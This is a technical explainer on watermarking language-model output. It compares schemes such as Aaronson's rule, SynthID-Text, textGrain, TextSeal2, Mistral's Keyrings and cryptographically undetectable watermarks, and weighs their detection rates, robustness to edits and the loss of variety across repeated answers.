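If every answer began at the first entry, the same prompt would always get the same answer. The provider therefore starts at a random place in the list and wraps round at the end. (Anthropic's pi analogy fits this scheme better than it fits Claude's own, which computes its numbers from the preceding words.)

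Detection is harder because the answer's starting position in the list is unknown. The detector has to compare the text with every position and keep the best match. Allowing for inserted and deleted words takes time proportional to $mnk^2$, where m is the length of the text, n is the length of the list and k is the length of the blocks compared. A longer list also makes a good match by chance more likely, but this is a minor problem for long texts, because the evidence grows exponentially with the length of the text and falls only linearly with the length of the list.

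To turn the match into a false-positive rate, the detector draws R new random lists and counts how many fit the text at least as well as the real one. The lowest probability it can report is 1/(R + 1), so supporting a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 requires 99,999 new lists, whereas Aaronson's score requires only a formula.

The guarantee for one answer is exact, and it covers several answers as long as they don't use the same part of the list. Two answers of 200 tokens each, starting at random points in a list of 100,000 entries, have about a 0.4% chance of overlapping. A service with millions of users would constantly produce overlapping answers unless it used a far longer list, which would slow the detector in proportion. This may be why the companies named above compute their numbers from the preceding words instead.

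### Choosing between drafts

A provider can also watermark text without changing the sampling routine. In *WaterMax* (Giboulot and Furon, 2024), the model writes several drafts as usual, and the provider runs the detector on each and keeps the one that looks most like watermarked text.

In its simplest form this is hopelessly expensive. If the false-positive rate is α, each draft has a probability α of passing the detector by luck. The chance that at least one of n drafts passes is

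$$1-(1-\alpha)^n.$$

For a false-positive rate of one in a million, a detection rate of 96% would take more than three million drafts.

Choosing piece by piece takes much less computation. Giboulot and Furon divide a text of 512 tokens into nine chunks of about 57. The model writes 15 drafts of the first chunk, the program keeps the best, the model writes 15 continuations of that, and so on. This finds a good text among 15⁹ possible ones, about 38 billion, without writing them all. In theory, the detection rate is again 96% at one false positive in a million, but the model writes the equivalent of 15 texts instead of three million. That is still 15 times the normal computation, and Sander, Chang and colleagues call the method impractical for production.

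Giboulot and Furon describe WaterMax as "almost" distortion-free. It falls short partly because identical drafts share a score, as in the tournament with three contestants, so a common draft is chosen less often than the model would write it. The program also makes the drafts differ by searching for several different openings for each chunk, and the model may rarely have written some of those openings on its own.

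*Distortion-Free Semantic Watermarks for Black-Box Generative Models* (2026) fixes the first fault with a method that gives each draft a code for its meaning and groups the drafts that share a code. It then runs Aaronson's race between the groups, with each group's speed proportional to the number of drafts in it. Averaged over keys, each of the N drafts has exactly a 1/N chance of reaching the user. Picking one of N ordinary drafts at random is the same as writing one ordinary draft, so the distribution doesn't change. The method needs no access to the model's probabilities, but the extra drafts cost money to generate.

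### What has to change under any one key

All these guarantees average over the keys that the provider might have drawn. Under the key it actually uses, a mark that is easy to detect must change the distribution a lot.

To prove this, write P(x) and Q(x), as before, for the original and the watermarked model's probabilities of answer x, but with Q for one fixed key. Let F be the set of texts that the detector flags. The detection rate is Q(F), the total probability that the watermarked model gives to texts in F. The false-positive rate on the model's own unmarked output is P(F). The difference between them is

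$$Q(F)-P(F)=\sum_{x\in F}\big(Q(x)-P(x)\big)\;\le\sum_{x:\,Q(x)>P(x)}\big(Q(x)-P(x)\big)=\tfrac12\sum_x|Q(x)-P(x)|.$$

The inequality holds because the sum is largest for the set containing exactly the texts with a positive difference. The last step holds because P and Q each add up to 1, so the total amount by which Q exceeds P equals the total amount by which it falls short of P. The right-hand side is the total variation distance between marked and unmarked output.

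A detector that catches 99% of marked answers and flags 1% of the same model's unmarked answers therefore needs a distance of at least 0.98. The two distributions hardly overlap. (The bound says nothing about human writing, which a detector might tell apart by its style without any watermark.)

The two-word example shows how this fits with an unchanged average. With the numbers 0.5 and 0.6, Aaronson's rule always selects "grey", a distance of 0.3 from the original 70–30 split. Under another key it always selects "overcast", a distance of 0.7. Since 70% of keys lead to "grey" and 30% to "overcast", the average distribution is exactly 70–30, but the average distance is 0.42. Over a few hundred words, such differences add up to the near-total separation that the detector needs.

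People without the watermark's key can sometimes measure the change by querying the model repeatedly. *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* (2024) applied a statistical test designed for red-green watermarks to a Gemma-7B model with SynthID-Text and detected the watermark, with a median p-value that rounded to 0.000 over 100 runs.

For someone who asks one question, though, the relevant guarantee is the one that holds on average over keys. The user writes the prompt without knowing the key and judges the answer by a standard that doesn't depend on the key, so the expected quality is exactly what it would be without the watermark.

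The guarantee is weaker for someone who asks the same question again. Suppose 5% of a model's answers to a certain prompt are wrong. Under Aaronson's rule, 5% of keys lead to a wrong answer, and a provider that drew one of those keys will give that wrong answer every time. Across many unrelated prompts, about as many answers are wrong as without the watermark.

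## What happens to variety when the same key is used for many answers?

A watermark that computes its random numbers from the key and the last few tokens makes repeated answers more alike. If someone repeats a prompt with the same key, the first token gets the same random number as before, so it tends to come out the same. When it does, the next number matches too. Under Aaronson's rule, this continues to the end, so the second answer is a copy of the first.

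Different prompts can produce the same effect on a smaller scale. Two unrelated answers may both reach the phrase "one of the most". The numbers for the next word are then identical, and if the model's probabilities are similar, the next word will probably be the same. So a service that used a single key would tend to continue each common phrase the same way for all of its millions of users.

Using a long list of random numbers instead of the preceding words only postpones the problem. Kuditipudi and colleagues, who use such a list, promise an unchanged distribution "up to a certain maximum generation budget".

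### The randomness a watermark uses up

Information theory gives the exact size of the loss. Write X for the answer and K for the key. Then

$$H(X|K) = H(X) - I(X;K).$$

H(X) is the entropy of the answer before the key is chosen. For a distortion-free watermark, it equals the entropy of the unwatermarked model's answers. H(X|K) is the entropy that remains after the provider fixes a key, averaged over the possible keys. I(X;K) is the mutual information between the answer and the key, which is the average number of bits by which knowing the key reduces uncertainty about the answer.

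The mutual information between the text and the key also measures the evidence available to a detector. For a distortion-free scheme, it equals the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the watermarked distribution under one key and the original distribution, averaged over keys, and no detector can work unless that divergence is large. The more the text depends on the key, therefore, the less variety remains among repeated answers that use the same key. Sander and colleagues prove a version of this for single tokens: a distortion-free scheme cannot get more detection evidence from a token than the entropy that the key removes from it.

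Take one choice between two equally likely words, which has 1 bit of entropy. Under Aaronson's rule the key settles the choice, so I(X;K) is 1 and H(X|K) is 0. A gentler scheme might use the key only to tilt the odds. Half of the keys would give the first word a 70% chance and the other half would give it 30%, so that the average stays at 50%. Under either kind of key, the remaining entropy is

$$-0.7\log_2 0.7 - 0.3\log_2 0.3 = 0.88 \text{ bits},$$

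and the key has used up the other 0.12. Two answers under the same key now agree with a probability of 0.7² + 0.3², or 58%, instead of 50%. The table gives the same calculation for other schemes.

| Scheme | Entropy used by the key (bits) | Entropy left for repeats (bits) | Chance that two answers agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| No watermark | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| SynthID-Text, one round | 0.09 | 0.91 | 56% |
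| Key tilts the odds 70–30 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 58% |
| Red-green, δ = 2 | 0.24 | 0.76 | 65% |
| Aaronson's rule | 1 | 0 | 100% |

On this measure the red-green watermark does much better than Aaronson's rule, even though it is the one that distorts single answers. It leans on the odds and then lets an ordinary random number decide. (With two equally likely words its lean also averages out over keys, which it doesn't do in general.)

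One round of SynthID-Text's tournament removes very little entropy, but the losses accumulate over the 30 rounds that Google's experiments generally used. After 30 rounds, less than an eighth of the original bit of entropy is left.

A provider doesn't have to give up this much randomness. Catching 99% of marked texts while falsely flagging 3 in 100,000 unmarked ones requires at least 10 nats of divergence, or about 15 bits. A 200-token answer that averages 1 bit per token has 200 bits of randomness, so in principle more than 90% of it could remain under a fixed key.

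Practical detectors need far more because they don't know the model's probabilities. With two equally likely words, Aaronson's rule removes a full bit of randomness from the choice, but the detector uses only the chosen word's number r. That number is the larger of two random ones, so its density is 2r instead of 1, and the detector gets an average of log₂ 2r, or 0.28 bits, of evidence. The other 0.72 bits are lost from the variety of repeated answers without helping detection.

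### Who notices

Public argument over watermarks has mostly been about single texts. Keyvan (2026), in *AI text watermarking and quality loss*, quotes the technology writer John Gruber, who thought it unacceptable to sacrifice "an iota of clarity, coherence, meaning, quality" for a hidden mark. A distortion-free scheme can meet that standard for one answer, on average over keys, and still reduce the variety among several answers generated with the same key.

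If the key fixes every choice, a user who presses retry because the first answer was poor gets the same poor answer again. Programs that generate many attempts and keep the best one lose more. Suppose a model solves a coding problem in 30% of its attempts. The probability that at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97%. If all ten attempts are copies, the probability stays at 30%. The average quality of an attempt is the same as without the watermark, so a test that runs each problem once would not reveal the loss.

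Other programs gauge a model's confidence by asking the same question perhaps 21 times, taking the majority answer and treating the size of the majority as a sign of reliability. If the model gives the right answer 60% of the time and one particular wrong answer otherwise, the majority of 21 independent answers is right about 83% of the time, and the vote is usually close enough to serve as a warning. With a key that fixes every choice, all 21 answers are the same, and under 40% of keys they are all wrong. This seems worse than the problem for the person pressing retry, who can at least see that the answer hasn't changed.

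The weaker schemes in the table do much less damage to all of these uses, but entropy is only a rough guide to the amount of damage. A choice between two synonyms can add as much entropy as a choice between two plots for a story, so a watermark that leaves 90% of the bits could still push most stories towards the same plot if the key happens to favour the word that starts it.

The problem also arises outside prototypes. In *Watermarking in vLLM*, Rialland, Veitner and Ruiz (2026) describe building Aaronson's rule into vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running language models, and treat output diversity as a separate problem to solve.

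### Leaving part of the choice to chance

Every remedy adds randomness that doesn't come from the key. SynthID-Text's tournament already picks its contestants at random. Using fewer rounds makes repeated answers differ more, but it also leaves less evidence of the watermark in each token.

Meta's TextSeal has two keys and tosses a coin at each token to decide which to use. With a fair coin and two equally likely words, a given key pair leaves half a bit of entropy on average, because both keys pick the same word half the time and the coin matters only when they differ. The detector has no record of which key was used for each token, so it has to average the scores from both, although only one carries any signal. Averaging halves the signal but reduces the noise only by a factor of √2, so the text would have to be about twice as long to be detected as reliably.

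The scheme called AutoMark mixes instead of switching. It converts each token's keyed number r into a value G on a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Then it draws a second such value, η, from ordinary private noise and combines them as

$$\rho\, G + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\;\eta.$$

The variances add up to ρ² + (1 − ρ²) = 1, so the mixture has the same bell curve as before. When it is converted back into a number between 0 and 1, it is again equally likely to fall anywhere in that range, so each token still wins Aaronson's race with the right probability. At ρ = 1 the key alone determines the numbers, and at ρ = 0 there is no watermark. Statisticians call this kind of mixture a Gaussian copula.

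TextSeal2, Meta's successor to TextSeal, keeps the two keys but merges their bell-curve values into one before adding the noise, so the detector always scores the right combination. Sander and colleagues report that setting ρ to 0.64, 0.81 or 0.93 removes about 30%, 50% or 70% of a token's entropy, and that these shares stay nearly the same across many shapes of distribution.

A fair comparison of schemes has to hold either variety or detection fixed. Sander and colleagues held variety fixed and measured it with Self-BLEU. BLEU measures how many short word sequences two texts share, and Self-BLEU averages this over all pairs of answers to the same question, so a lower value means more variety. The researchers asked Qwen3.5-9B 100 questions, collected 32 answers to each under a fixed key, and adjusted every scheme to match the Self-BLEU of the original TextSeal. They then measured how many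 200-token answers each detector caught at a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000.

| Scheme | Detection rate at equal diversity |
|---|---|
| TextSeal (coin toss) | 81% |
| SynthID-Text | 89% |
| textGrain | 89% |
| AutoMark's mixture | 91% |
| TextSeal2 | 91% |

The margins of error are 1 to 4 percentage points, so the last four rows are hard to tell apart, but the coin toss is clearly behind. The gap between TextSeal2 and TextSeal is wider on 100-token answers, where TextSeal2 catches 22 points more on this model, 10 more on Llama-3.1-8B and 8 more on Qwen3.5-27B.

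So SynthID-Text performs respectably against competing methods when they have the same variety. But how much variety a service using it keeps depends on the number of rounds and on how often the provider changes its keys.

### OpenAI's textGrain

OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (October 2026) introduced textGrain, which lets the provider set in advance how much randomness can be lost. The 70–30 tilt above comes from an example by Li Xiang, the first author of textGrain's technical report, whom 樊 (2026) interviewed for the newspaper *China Science Daily* in *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*. In his example, the model completes "The weather today is very ..." with "warm" or "cold", each with a 50% chance. Some keys tilt the odds towards "warm" and as many tilt them towards "cold", but both words remain possible under every key.

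Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, set out the mechanism in formulas. For every token, the program does the following:

1. From the key and the preceding tokens, it sorts the vocabulary into B blocks and fills a table of B rows and m columns with pseudorandom scores, one row for each block. It also picks a column, and each column is equally likely.
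2. It adds up the model's probabilities within each block.
3. It assigns a probability to every cell of the table, putting as much as it can on cells with high scores. Each row must add up to the model's probability for that block, and each column must add up to 1/m.
4. It takes the probabilities in the chosen column, scales them up to a total of 1 and draws a block with an ordinary random number. Then it draws a token from within that block, in proportion to the model's own probabilities.

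The third step has one more condition, which is the budget. If the key had no influence, the probability in each cell would simply be the row total times the column total. The program may depart from this only so far that

$$D \le \beta H,$$

where D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the cells it chose and the cells without any influence, H is the entropy of the token, and β is a share between 0 and 1. D is exactly the mutual information between token and key, so β caps the share of the token's randomness that the key may use up. At least 1 − β of it remains for repeated answers.

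In Li's example, suppose that "warm" and "cold" fall into different blocks and the table has two columns. The cells might then be:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "warm" | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.5 |
| "cold" | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.5 |

If the key picks column 1, "warm" has a chance of 0.35/0.5, or 70%. If it picks column 2, the chance is 30%. The row total ensures that the average across keys is 50%. If the key had no influence, every cell would hold 0.25, and the table diverges from that by 0.12 bits. The choice has 1 bit of entropy, so this tilt corresponds to a budget of 12%. A budget of 50% would allow a tilt of 89% to 11%.

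The budget is zero when only one token is possible, and the key may use more when many tokens would do. Li told 樊 that earlier schemes could also keep some randomness, but that their strength settings didn't show directly how much freedom they used up. A direct measure is convenient for a provider, although Sander and colleagues doubt that it improves detection much. They calculate that optimising each token separately can improve the signal-to-noise ratio by only a few percent over a constant ρ.

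Detection works much as it does for Aaronson's rule. The detector rebuilds the table and, for each token, finds the cell for the token's block and the chosen column. It then converts the cell's score into a number between 0 and 1 and uses that number in place of r in Aaronson's formula.

Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports that with a target false-positive rate of 1%, the detector found the mark in about 80% of 200-token psychology passages and about 95% of 400-token ones. Detection was "substantially lower" in mathematics, where the model has less choice of words. textGrain cannot compensate by marking the text more strongly, because its budget is a share of the entropy.

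In passages of 400 tokens, replacing 10% of the words with synonyms reduced the watermark's detection rate from 92% to 66%, and replacing 25% reduced it to 17%. With a window of three preceding tokens, as in Meta's tests, a token provides usable evidence only if it and the three before it are unchanged. Changing a quarter of the tokens at random therefore leaves only 0.75⁴, or 32%, with usable evidence.

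Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee prove that textGrain is harder to detect after editing than Aaronson's rule, at least in long texts where the model has little choice of tokens. They consider a text of n tokens in which a share n^(−p) still carries the mark. The model's uncertainty about each token, measured as one minus the probability of the most likely token, is n^(−q). With a fixed number of columns, some detector can find textGrain if p + q < 1/2. For Aaronson's rule the condition is 2p + q < 1, which allows more editing whenever q > 0.

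Suppose, for example, that a text has 10,000 tokens and the most likely candidate for each has a 90% chance, so q is 1/4. If we ignore constant factors, which the theory doesn't determine, textGrain needs about 10% of the marked tokens to survive, while Aaronson's rule needs only about 3%. In text where the model is very unsure of each word, q is zero and the two conditions are the same.

textGrain is fragile because it has a limited number of columns, and detection becomes easier when that number grows with the length of the text. The entropy budget that keeps answers varied doesn't by itself explain the fragility. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee show this with a toy scheme that follows Aaronson's choice with a fixed probability and otherwise draws as usual. The scheme removes as much entropy as textGrain, yet it can still be detected in a case where textGrain can't.

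OpenAI ran its Astra model on several established benchmarks with the watermark on and found no practically meaningful drop in quality, according to 樊. This is expected from a scheme that leaves the average distribution unchanged. But a benchmark that scores one answer per question would give the same result under Aaronson's rule, so it is weak evidence about variety. Better evidence would be the success rate over ten attempts at the same problem, or the reliability of a poll, using the same key each time.

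### Mistral's Keyrings and TextOrca

Another way to vary the answers is to change the key. If the provider drew a new key for every request and then threw it away, repeated answers would be as varied as without a watermark, but no detector could find the mark. Mistral's *Keyrings and TextOrca* (December 2026) describes a compromise. The provider holds a fixed set of L keyrings, each with m keys, and draws one keyring at random for each request without recording which. It then uses Aaronson's rule to choose each token in the answer.

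Two answers to the same prompt share a keyring with probability 1/L, in which case they may be copies; otherwise they are independent from the first word. Mistral tested sets of 1, 4, 16 and 64 keyrings. In the worst case, where a keyring fixes the whole answer, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts at the coding problem that the model solves 30% of the time would be as follows:

| Keyrings | Average chance of a success in ten attempts |
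|---|---|
| 1 | 30% |
| 4 | 74% |
| 16 | 93% |
| 64 | 96% |
| No watermark | 97% |

Sixty-four keyrings would therefore remove nearly all of the damage for someone who makes ten attempts, but not for someone who makes a thousand, because in this worst case there are only 64 different answers.

The entropy identity gives the same result in bits. Drawing one of 64 keyrings adds log₂ 64 = 6 bits of private randomness to each answer, regardless of length. A detector that tries all 64 keyrings has 64 chances of a false match, so it must require a match that is 64 times less likely to occur by chance. This takes another 6 bits of evidence, which is a small amount for a text of several hundred tokens.

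With textGrain, a share of the randomness in each answer is private, so the amount grows with the answer's length and no fixed number of answers exhausts it. But repeated answers are all biased in the same direction. Somebody who presses retry once is probably better off with keyrings, since the second answer will almost always be independent of the first. For a program that takes thousands of samples of one prompt, textGrain may be safer.

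Mistral's optional setting uses AutoMark's mixture to add private noise to the keyed values, with ρ = 0.95 in the version Mistral compared with other schemes. Even two answers from the same keyring can then differ, but detection is slightly weaker.

The detector, TextOrca, sorts tokens into bands by probability and gives more weight to those likely to carry more evidence. Like Aaronson's unweighted total, the weighted total follows a known formula in unmarked text, so the provider can set the false-positive rate without first calibrating the detector on human texts.

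The two versions of Keyrings caught between 91% and 95% of marked 256-token answers to a set of prompts called ML4, with a target false-positive rate of 0.1%. Mistral measured the loss of diversity as the rise in Self-BLEU compared with unwatermarked answers, and capped that rise at 3.3 points for its comparison. With the loss of diversity matched, both versions beat SynthID-Text, textGrain and TextSeal2, and they kept their lead on Qwen3.6-27B and Qwen3.5-9B. Mistral found no significant difference in quality or in agent tests.

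Part of TextOrca's lead comes from its detector. When Mistral ran that detector on text marked by TextSeal, it caught more of the text than TextSeal's own detector did. Any provider using a rule like Aaronson's could adopt the better scoring, then make its answers more varied by weakening the key's influence until detection returns to its earlier level.

Mistral also had the method's guarantees proved in Lean 4, a language in which a computer verifies every step of a proof. The central guarantees are that each token follows the model's distribution exactly, which makes the method distortion-free at each step, and that the detector's probability never understates the risk of a false alarm. The detection rates and Self-BLEU figures are measurements and could change with a different set of prompts.

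### Who ran the comparisons

Each company tested its own scheme against the others and reported a good result for it. In OpenAI's tests, textGrain "matched or exceeded" the other approaches, including SynthID-Text, but Rijo notes that the company published no figures for the comparison. In Meta's tests, TextSeal2 did better than textGrain on one model, equally well on another and slightly worse on the third. In Mistral's tests, Keyrings did better than both textGrain and TextSeal2.

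Such differences can have ordinary causes besides favouritism. OpenAI hadn't released textGrain's code when Meta ran its tests, so Sander and colleagues wrote their own version, and they warn that OpenAI's settings may differ. The ranking also depends on the measure of diversity, since textGrain moved slightly ahead of TextSeal2 when they replaced Self-BLEU with the share of distinct four-token sequences. OpenAI's published figures use a false-positive rate of 1%, while Meta's and Mistral's use 0.1%, so textGrain's 80% at 200 tokens cannot be compared with Mistral's 91–95% at 256.

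The comparisons agree more on how much variety is lost than on which scheme does best. All three companies found that a watermark can leave a good deal of private randomness in each answer and still be detectable in a few hundred tokens of ordinary prose. A provider that gives every user the same answer to the same prompt could therefore have kept more variety, but chose a simple scheme or a very strong signal instead.

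## Can a watermark be made impossible to notice without the key?

The watermarks that AI companies use repeat the same bias whenever the same few words come up, so an outsider who collects enough text can find the pattern. *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and Zamir, 2023) shows how to remove that pattern. If a standard cryptographic assumption holds, no practical program without the key can distinguish the watermarked model from the original, however many answers it collects.

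### A stronger guarantee than distortion-free

Golowich and Moitra (2025), in *Edit Distance Robust Watermarks via Indexing Pseudorandom Codes*, give an extreme example of how weak a guarantee "distortion-free" is. In their example, a model writes a string of random bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The provider draws one such string, keeps it as the key and returns it to everyone who asks. The scheme is distortion-free because the first caller gets a perfectly random string, as they would from the original model, but every later caller gets the same string.

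Kuditipudi and colleagues' scheme, which uses a long list of random numbers, has a milder form of this fault. Once the key is fixed, the starting position in the list determines the whole answer to a prompt, so a list of 100,000 entries allows at most 100,000 answers. Someone who kept repeating the prompt would probably see a duplicate within a few hundred tries.

Christ and colleagues define "undetectable" by a test that covers any number of answers. A program D can query two systems. One is the original model, and the other is either the original again or the watermarked version. D may send any prompts, choosing each in the light of earlier answers, and finally outputs 1 or 0. The watermark is undetectable if, for every efficient D,

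$$\left|\Pr[D^{\text{Model, Model}}=1]-\Pr[D^{\text{Model, Watermarked}}=1]\right|\le \text{negl}(\lambda).$$

The security parameter λ sets the length of the key in bits. "Efficient" means that D's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of λ. The right-hand side is a quantity that shrinks faster than one over any power of λ.

The definition has to exclude programs with unlimited time, because such a program could collect a moderate number of answers and try every possible key, up to 3 × 10³⁸ of them for a 128-bit key, until one made the detector report a mark. An undetectable watermark may therefore alter the distribution of even a single answer, as long as no feasible computation could reveal the change. For this reason, Golowich and Moitra note that an undetectable watermark isn't strictly stronger than a distortion-free one.

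### Using the start of the answer as a seed

The construction works on bits instead of tokens. GPT-4's vocabulary has 100,277 tokens, so 17 bits are enough to give each one a number. The program writes a token's number bit by bit, calculating the chance of each bit from the model's probabilities. Every token keeps the probability the model gave it.

With bits, the detector no longer needs the model's probabilities. If the model gives the next bit a probability p of being 1, the program takes a number u between 0 and 1 and writes 1 if u is at most p, and 0 otherwise. Low values of u therefore go with 1s and high values with 0s, whatever p is. The detector adds ln(1/u) for every 1 and ln(1/(1 − u)) for every 0. Unmarked text scores 1 per bit on average, and marked text scores 1 + H ln 2, where H is the bit's entropy in bits. The marked score is 1.69 when 1 and 0 are equally likely and 1.06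 when the split is 99% to 1%.

To avoid repetition, the program must never use the same u twice. It could compute u from the key, the bit's position and a label unique to the answer, but the detector would need to know the label. If the label were a counter, the detector would have to try every value the service had used. If it were a random string, the provider would have to put it somewhere in the text, where others could see it.

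Christ and colleagues use the beginning of the answer as the label:

1. The program writes the first bits with ordinary random numbers. For each bit it adds −log₂ of that bit's probability to a running total, which measures how much randomness the text has used so far.
2. When the total reaches λ, the program stores everything it has written as the seed.
3. It computes u for each later bit from the key, the seed and the bit's position.

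The detector isn't given the point where the seed ends, so it tries every possible end point. It reports a watermark if the n bits after any of them score more than n + λ√n, which is λ standard deviations above the score expected by chance.

If λ is 128 and each token uses 1 bit of randomness, the first 128 tokens form the seed and carry no mark. An answer that never reaches 128 bits, such as a plain "yes", is entirely unmarked.

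### Why the repetition disappears

By definition, any particular seed with a total of λ bits has a probability of at most $2^{-\lambda}$. After t answers, the chance that the next one repeats an earlier seed is at most $t\,2^{-\lambda}$. For λ = 128 and a billion answers, that is about 3 in 10³⁰. As long as no seed repeats, the pseudorandom function computes every number from a new input, so noticing the watermark would require telling the function's outputs from true randomness.

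A fixed window does not give this protection. In *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes*, Christ and Gunn (2024) calculate that windows of ℓ random bits begin to repeat after about $2^{\ell/2}$ samples. An outsider can also force a repeat by asking for answers that contain a certain phrase. In the construction of Christ and colleagues, asking for a fixed opening only makes the seed end later, because predictable words add almost nothing to the total.

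The theorem states that every language model has a watermarking scheme with three properties:

- The watermark is undetectable.
- The false-positive rate is negligible for any text written without knowledge of the key.
- The detector almost always recognises an answer of L bits if the model used at least $(4/\ln 2)\,\lambda\sqrt{L}$ bits of randomness to write it.

The proof assumes that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but which no efficient program can reverse. Nearly all modern cryptography depends on them.

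The key still uses up randomness, as the entropy identity requires. Once the seed is chosen, the key determines every later bit, so repeated answers differ only because their seeds differ. But the seed supplies about 128 bits of private randomness, compared with 6 bits from Mistral's 64 keyrings. The seed is in the text, so the detector doesn't have to try 2¹²⁸ possibilities. Pressing retry gives a new answer, and ten attempts at a coding problem are as likely to include a success as without the watermark.

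### What this means for quality

If an undetectable watermark lowered a model's success rate on some coding problems from 80% to 79%, a program could collect 50,000 attempts each from the model with and without the watermark, run them and compare the success rates. It would recognise the watermarked model about 98% of the time, with very little computing. That contradicts the definition of undetectable, so an undetectable watermark cannot cause such a loss.

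The argument applies to any score that an efficient program can calculate, from one answer or from many. It therefore covers variety, the success rate over ten attempts and the reliability of a majority vote, none of which a distortion-free scheme protects. Zhao and colleagues rank undetectability as the strongest guarantee of quality for this reason. Undetectability should also reassure people who rely on human judgement, because if raters could reliably tell the two models apart, their answers could be used to break the pseudorandom function.

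Christ and Gunn concede that a watermark may not need to be undetectable, since some noticeable changes do no harm. They argue for the strict standard because nobody can test quality in every use of a model. Golowich and Moitra add that developers build many safety measures into their models, and small losses from each could add up. An undetectable watermark would add only a negligible amount to the total loss.

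The guarantee covers the text but not the time taken to produce it, and it holds only if λ is large enough. At λ = 16, about 300 answers could give an even chance that two share a seed.

Users can also avoid an undetectable watermark by requesting one token at a time, each time supplying the text so far as the start of the answer. Each single-token answer has to look as it would without a watermark, so the combined text is unmarked. Christ and colleagues prove that this works against every undetectable scheme if the service lets users specify how an answer begins. They calculated that at GPT-4's 2023 prices, an 8,000-token text would have cost about $960 this way instead of $0.48.

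### Codes that look random

If someone changes one word in the seed, the detector computes the wrong numbers for everything after it. Christ and colleagues also give a version that periodically starts a new seed, but it still needs an unbroken stretch of text. Christ and Gunn set out to make an undetectable watermark that tolerates scattered changes.

Engineers protect messages against errors with error-correcting codes, which add redundancy. The simplest repeats every bit three times so that the receiver can take the majority, but anyone can see the repetition. Christ and Gunn introduced pseudorandom codes, whose codewords can be recognised with the key, even after errors, but look random to anyone without it.

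The provider draws a new codeword for each answer and uses its bits to steer the bits of the text. If the model gives the next bit a chance p of being 1, the program writes 1 with these probabilities:

| Code bit | If p is at most ½ | If p is above ½ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2p | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 2p − 1 |

The two rows average to p in both columns, so the model's probabilities don't change as long as the code bits look random. If p is 50%, the text always matches the code bit. If p is 70%, the two match 80% of the time, and if p is 99%, they match only 51% of the time. The text can therefore differ from the codeword before anyone edits it, so the code has to correct for mismatches caused by uneven probabilities as well as for later changes.

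Christ and Gunn hide the redundancy in parity checks. A parity check is a small set of positions, say the 12th, 305th and 881st bits, at which an undamaged codeword always has an even number of 1s. The key lists many such sets. A random string passes about half of the checks, and a damaged codeword passes slightly more. If each bit has been flipped with probability q, a check on t positions succeeds with probability

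$$\tfrac12+\tfrac12(1-2q)^t.$$

With 20% of the bits flipped, as in text made entirely of 70–30 choices, checks on three positions succeed 60.8% of the time, and about 340 checks are enough to put the number of successes four standard deviations above chance. But a codeword of 10,000 bits has only about 170 billion sets of three positions, so an outsider could search them all. With ten positions per check, there are about 10³³ sets, far too many to search, but the success rate falls to 50.3% and the detector needs about 440,000 checks. Since the code has fewer checks than bits, the text would have to be at least 26,000 tokens long. To balance secrecy against resistance to errors, Christ and Gunn let the number of positions per check grow with the logarithm of the codeword's length.

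The codewords look random if a problem called learning parity with noise is hard. The problem involves a secret string of bits. Each sample gives a random selection of positions in the string and a bit that records whether the secret bits at those positions contain an odd number of 1s, though the recorded bit is sometimes flipped at random. The assumption is that no efficient program can tell the recorded bits from coin tosses. Christ and Gunn need either an especially strong version of this assumption or a second one, that a hidden parity check is hard to find. They changed their parameters after a reviewer pointed out that their original version of the second assumption was false.

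This is a less secure foundation than one-way functions alone. *Cryptanalysis of LDPC-Based Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (2025) estimates the cost of attacks at specific parameter sizes and carries some of them out on working watermarks. A proof that holds for sufficiently large parameters doesn't make a particular product secure. In *Improved Pseudorandom Codes from Permuted Puzzles*, Christ, Golowich and colleagues (2025) build codes differently, by secretly rearranging an ordinary error-correcting code and adding noise.

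A watermark that is both undetectable and robust requires a pseudorandom code. *Ideal Pseudorandom Codes* (Alrabiah, Ananth and colleagues, 2024) shows this by considering a model that writes random strings. If a provider can mark these strings undetectably and the mark survives errors, the marked strings are themselves codewords of a pseudorandom code.

### Insertions and deletions

Deleting a bit is worse than changing it, because every later bit moves out of place. Christ and Gunn therefore encode each code bit as the majority value of a long block of text bits, which a small shift rarely changes. Their proof requires that deletions be random and that the text's disagreements with the codeword be independent of each other. Golowich and Moitra object that words in real language depend strongly on the words before them.

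Golowich and Moitra's remedy treats each token as a position in a codeword. Roughly speaking, the program favours tokens whose positions contain a 1. The detector records which positions appear in the text and ignores their order, so adding or removing a token changes at most one entry instead of shifting all the later ones. The mark survives a constant fraction of insertions, deletions and substitutions, even if an opponent chooses them.

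Their cryptographic assumption is weaker than Christ and Gunn's. It requires pseudorandom functions whose outputs each depend on only a few input bits and need to look random only on random inputs. But the scheme has stricter requirements for the text. The vocabulary must grow with λ, and the average entropy per token must be at least a constant fraction of the maximum. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the maximum is 16.6 bits, so text with 1 bit per token reaches only 6% of it.

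### Watermarks that anyone can check

All these detectors need a secret key, so the public has to trust whoever holds it. A provider could publish the key, but then anyone could watermark their own text. In *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models*, Fairoze, Garg and colleagues avoid this with a digital signature, which only the holder of a private key can produce but anyone can verify with a public key.

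The model writes an opening passage as usual. The provider signs a hash of that passage, adds error correction and scrambles the result so that its bits look random. To hide those bits in the text that follows, the model writes candidates for each block of 16 or 32 characters until one hashes to the next one or two bits. Matching two bits takes four candidates on average. The signature has 328 or 360 bits and fills about 1,000 to 2,000 tokens.

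This requires nearly every block to have several plausible continuations. After "Tyrannosaurus" the next word is almost certainly "Rex", and if "Rex" has the wrong hash, the program must either write something unlikely or leave an error in the signature. The version with error correction allows two such errors. The guarantee that the output looks unchanged therefore depends on the text, unlike the guarantee from Christ and colleagues, which holds for any text.

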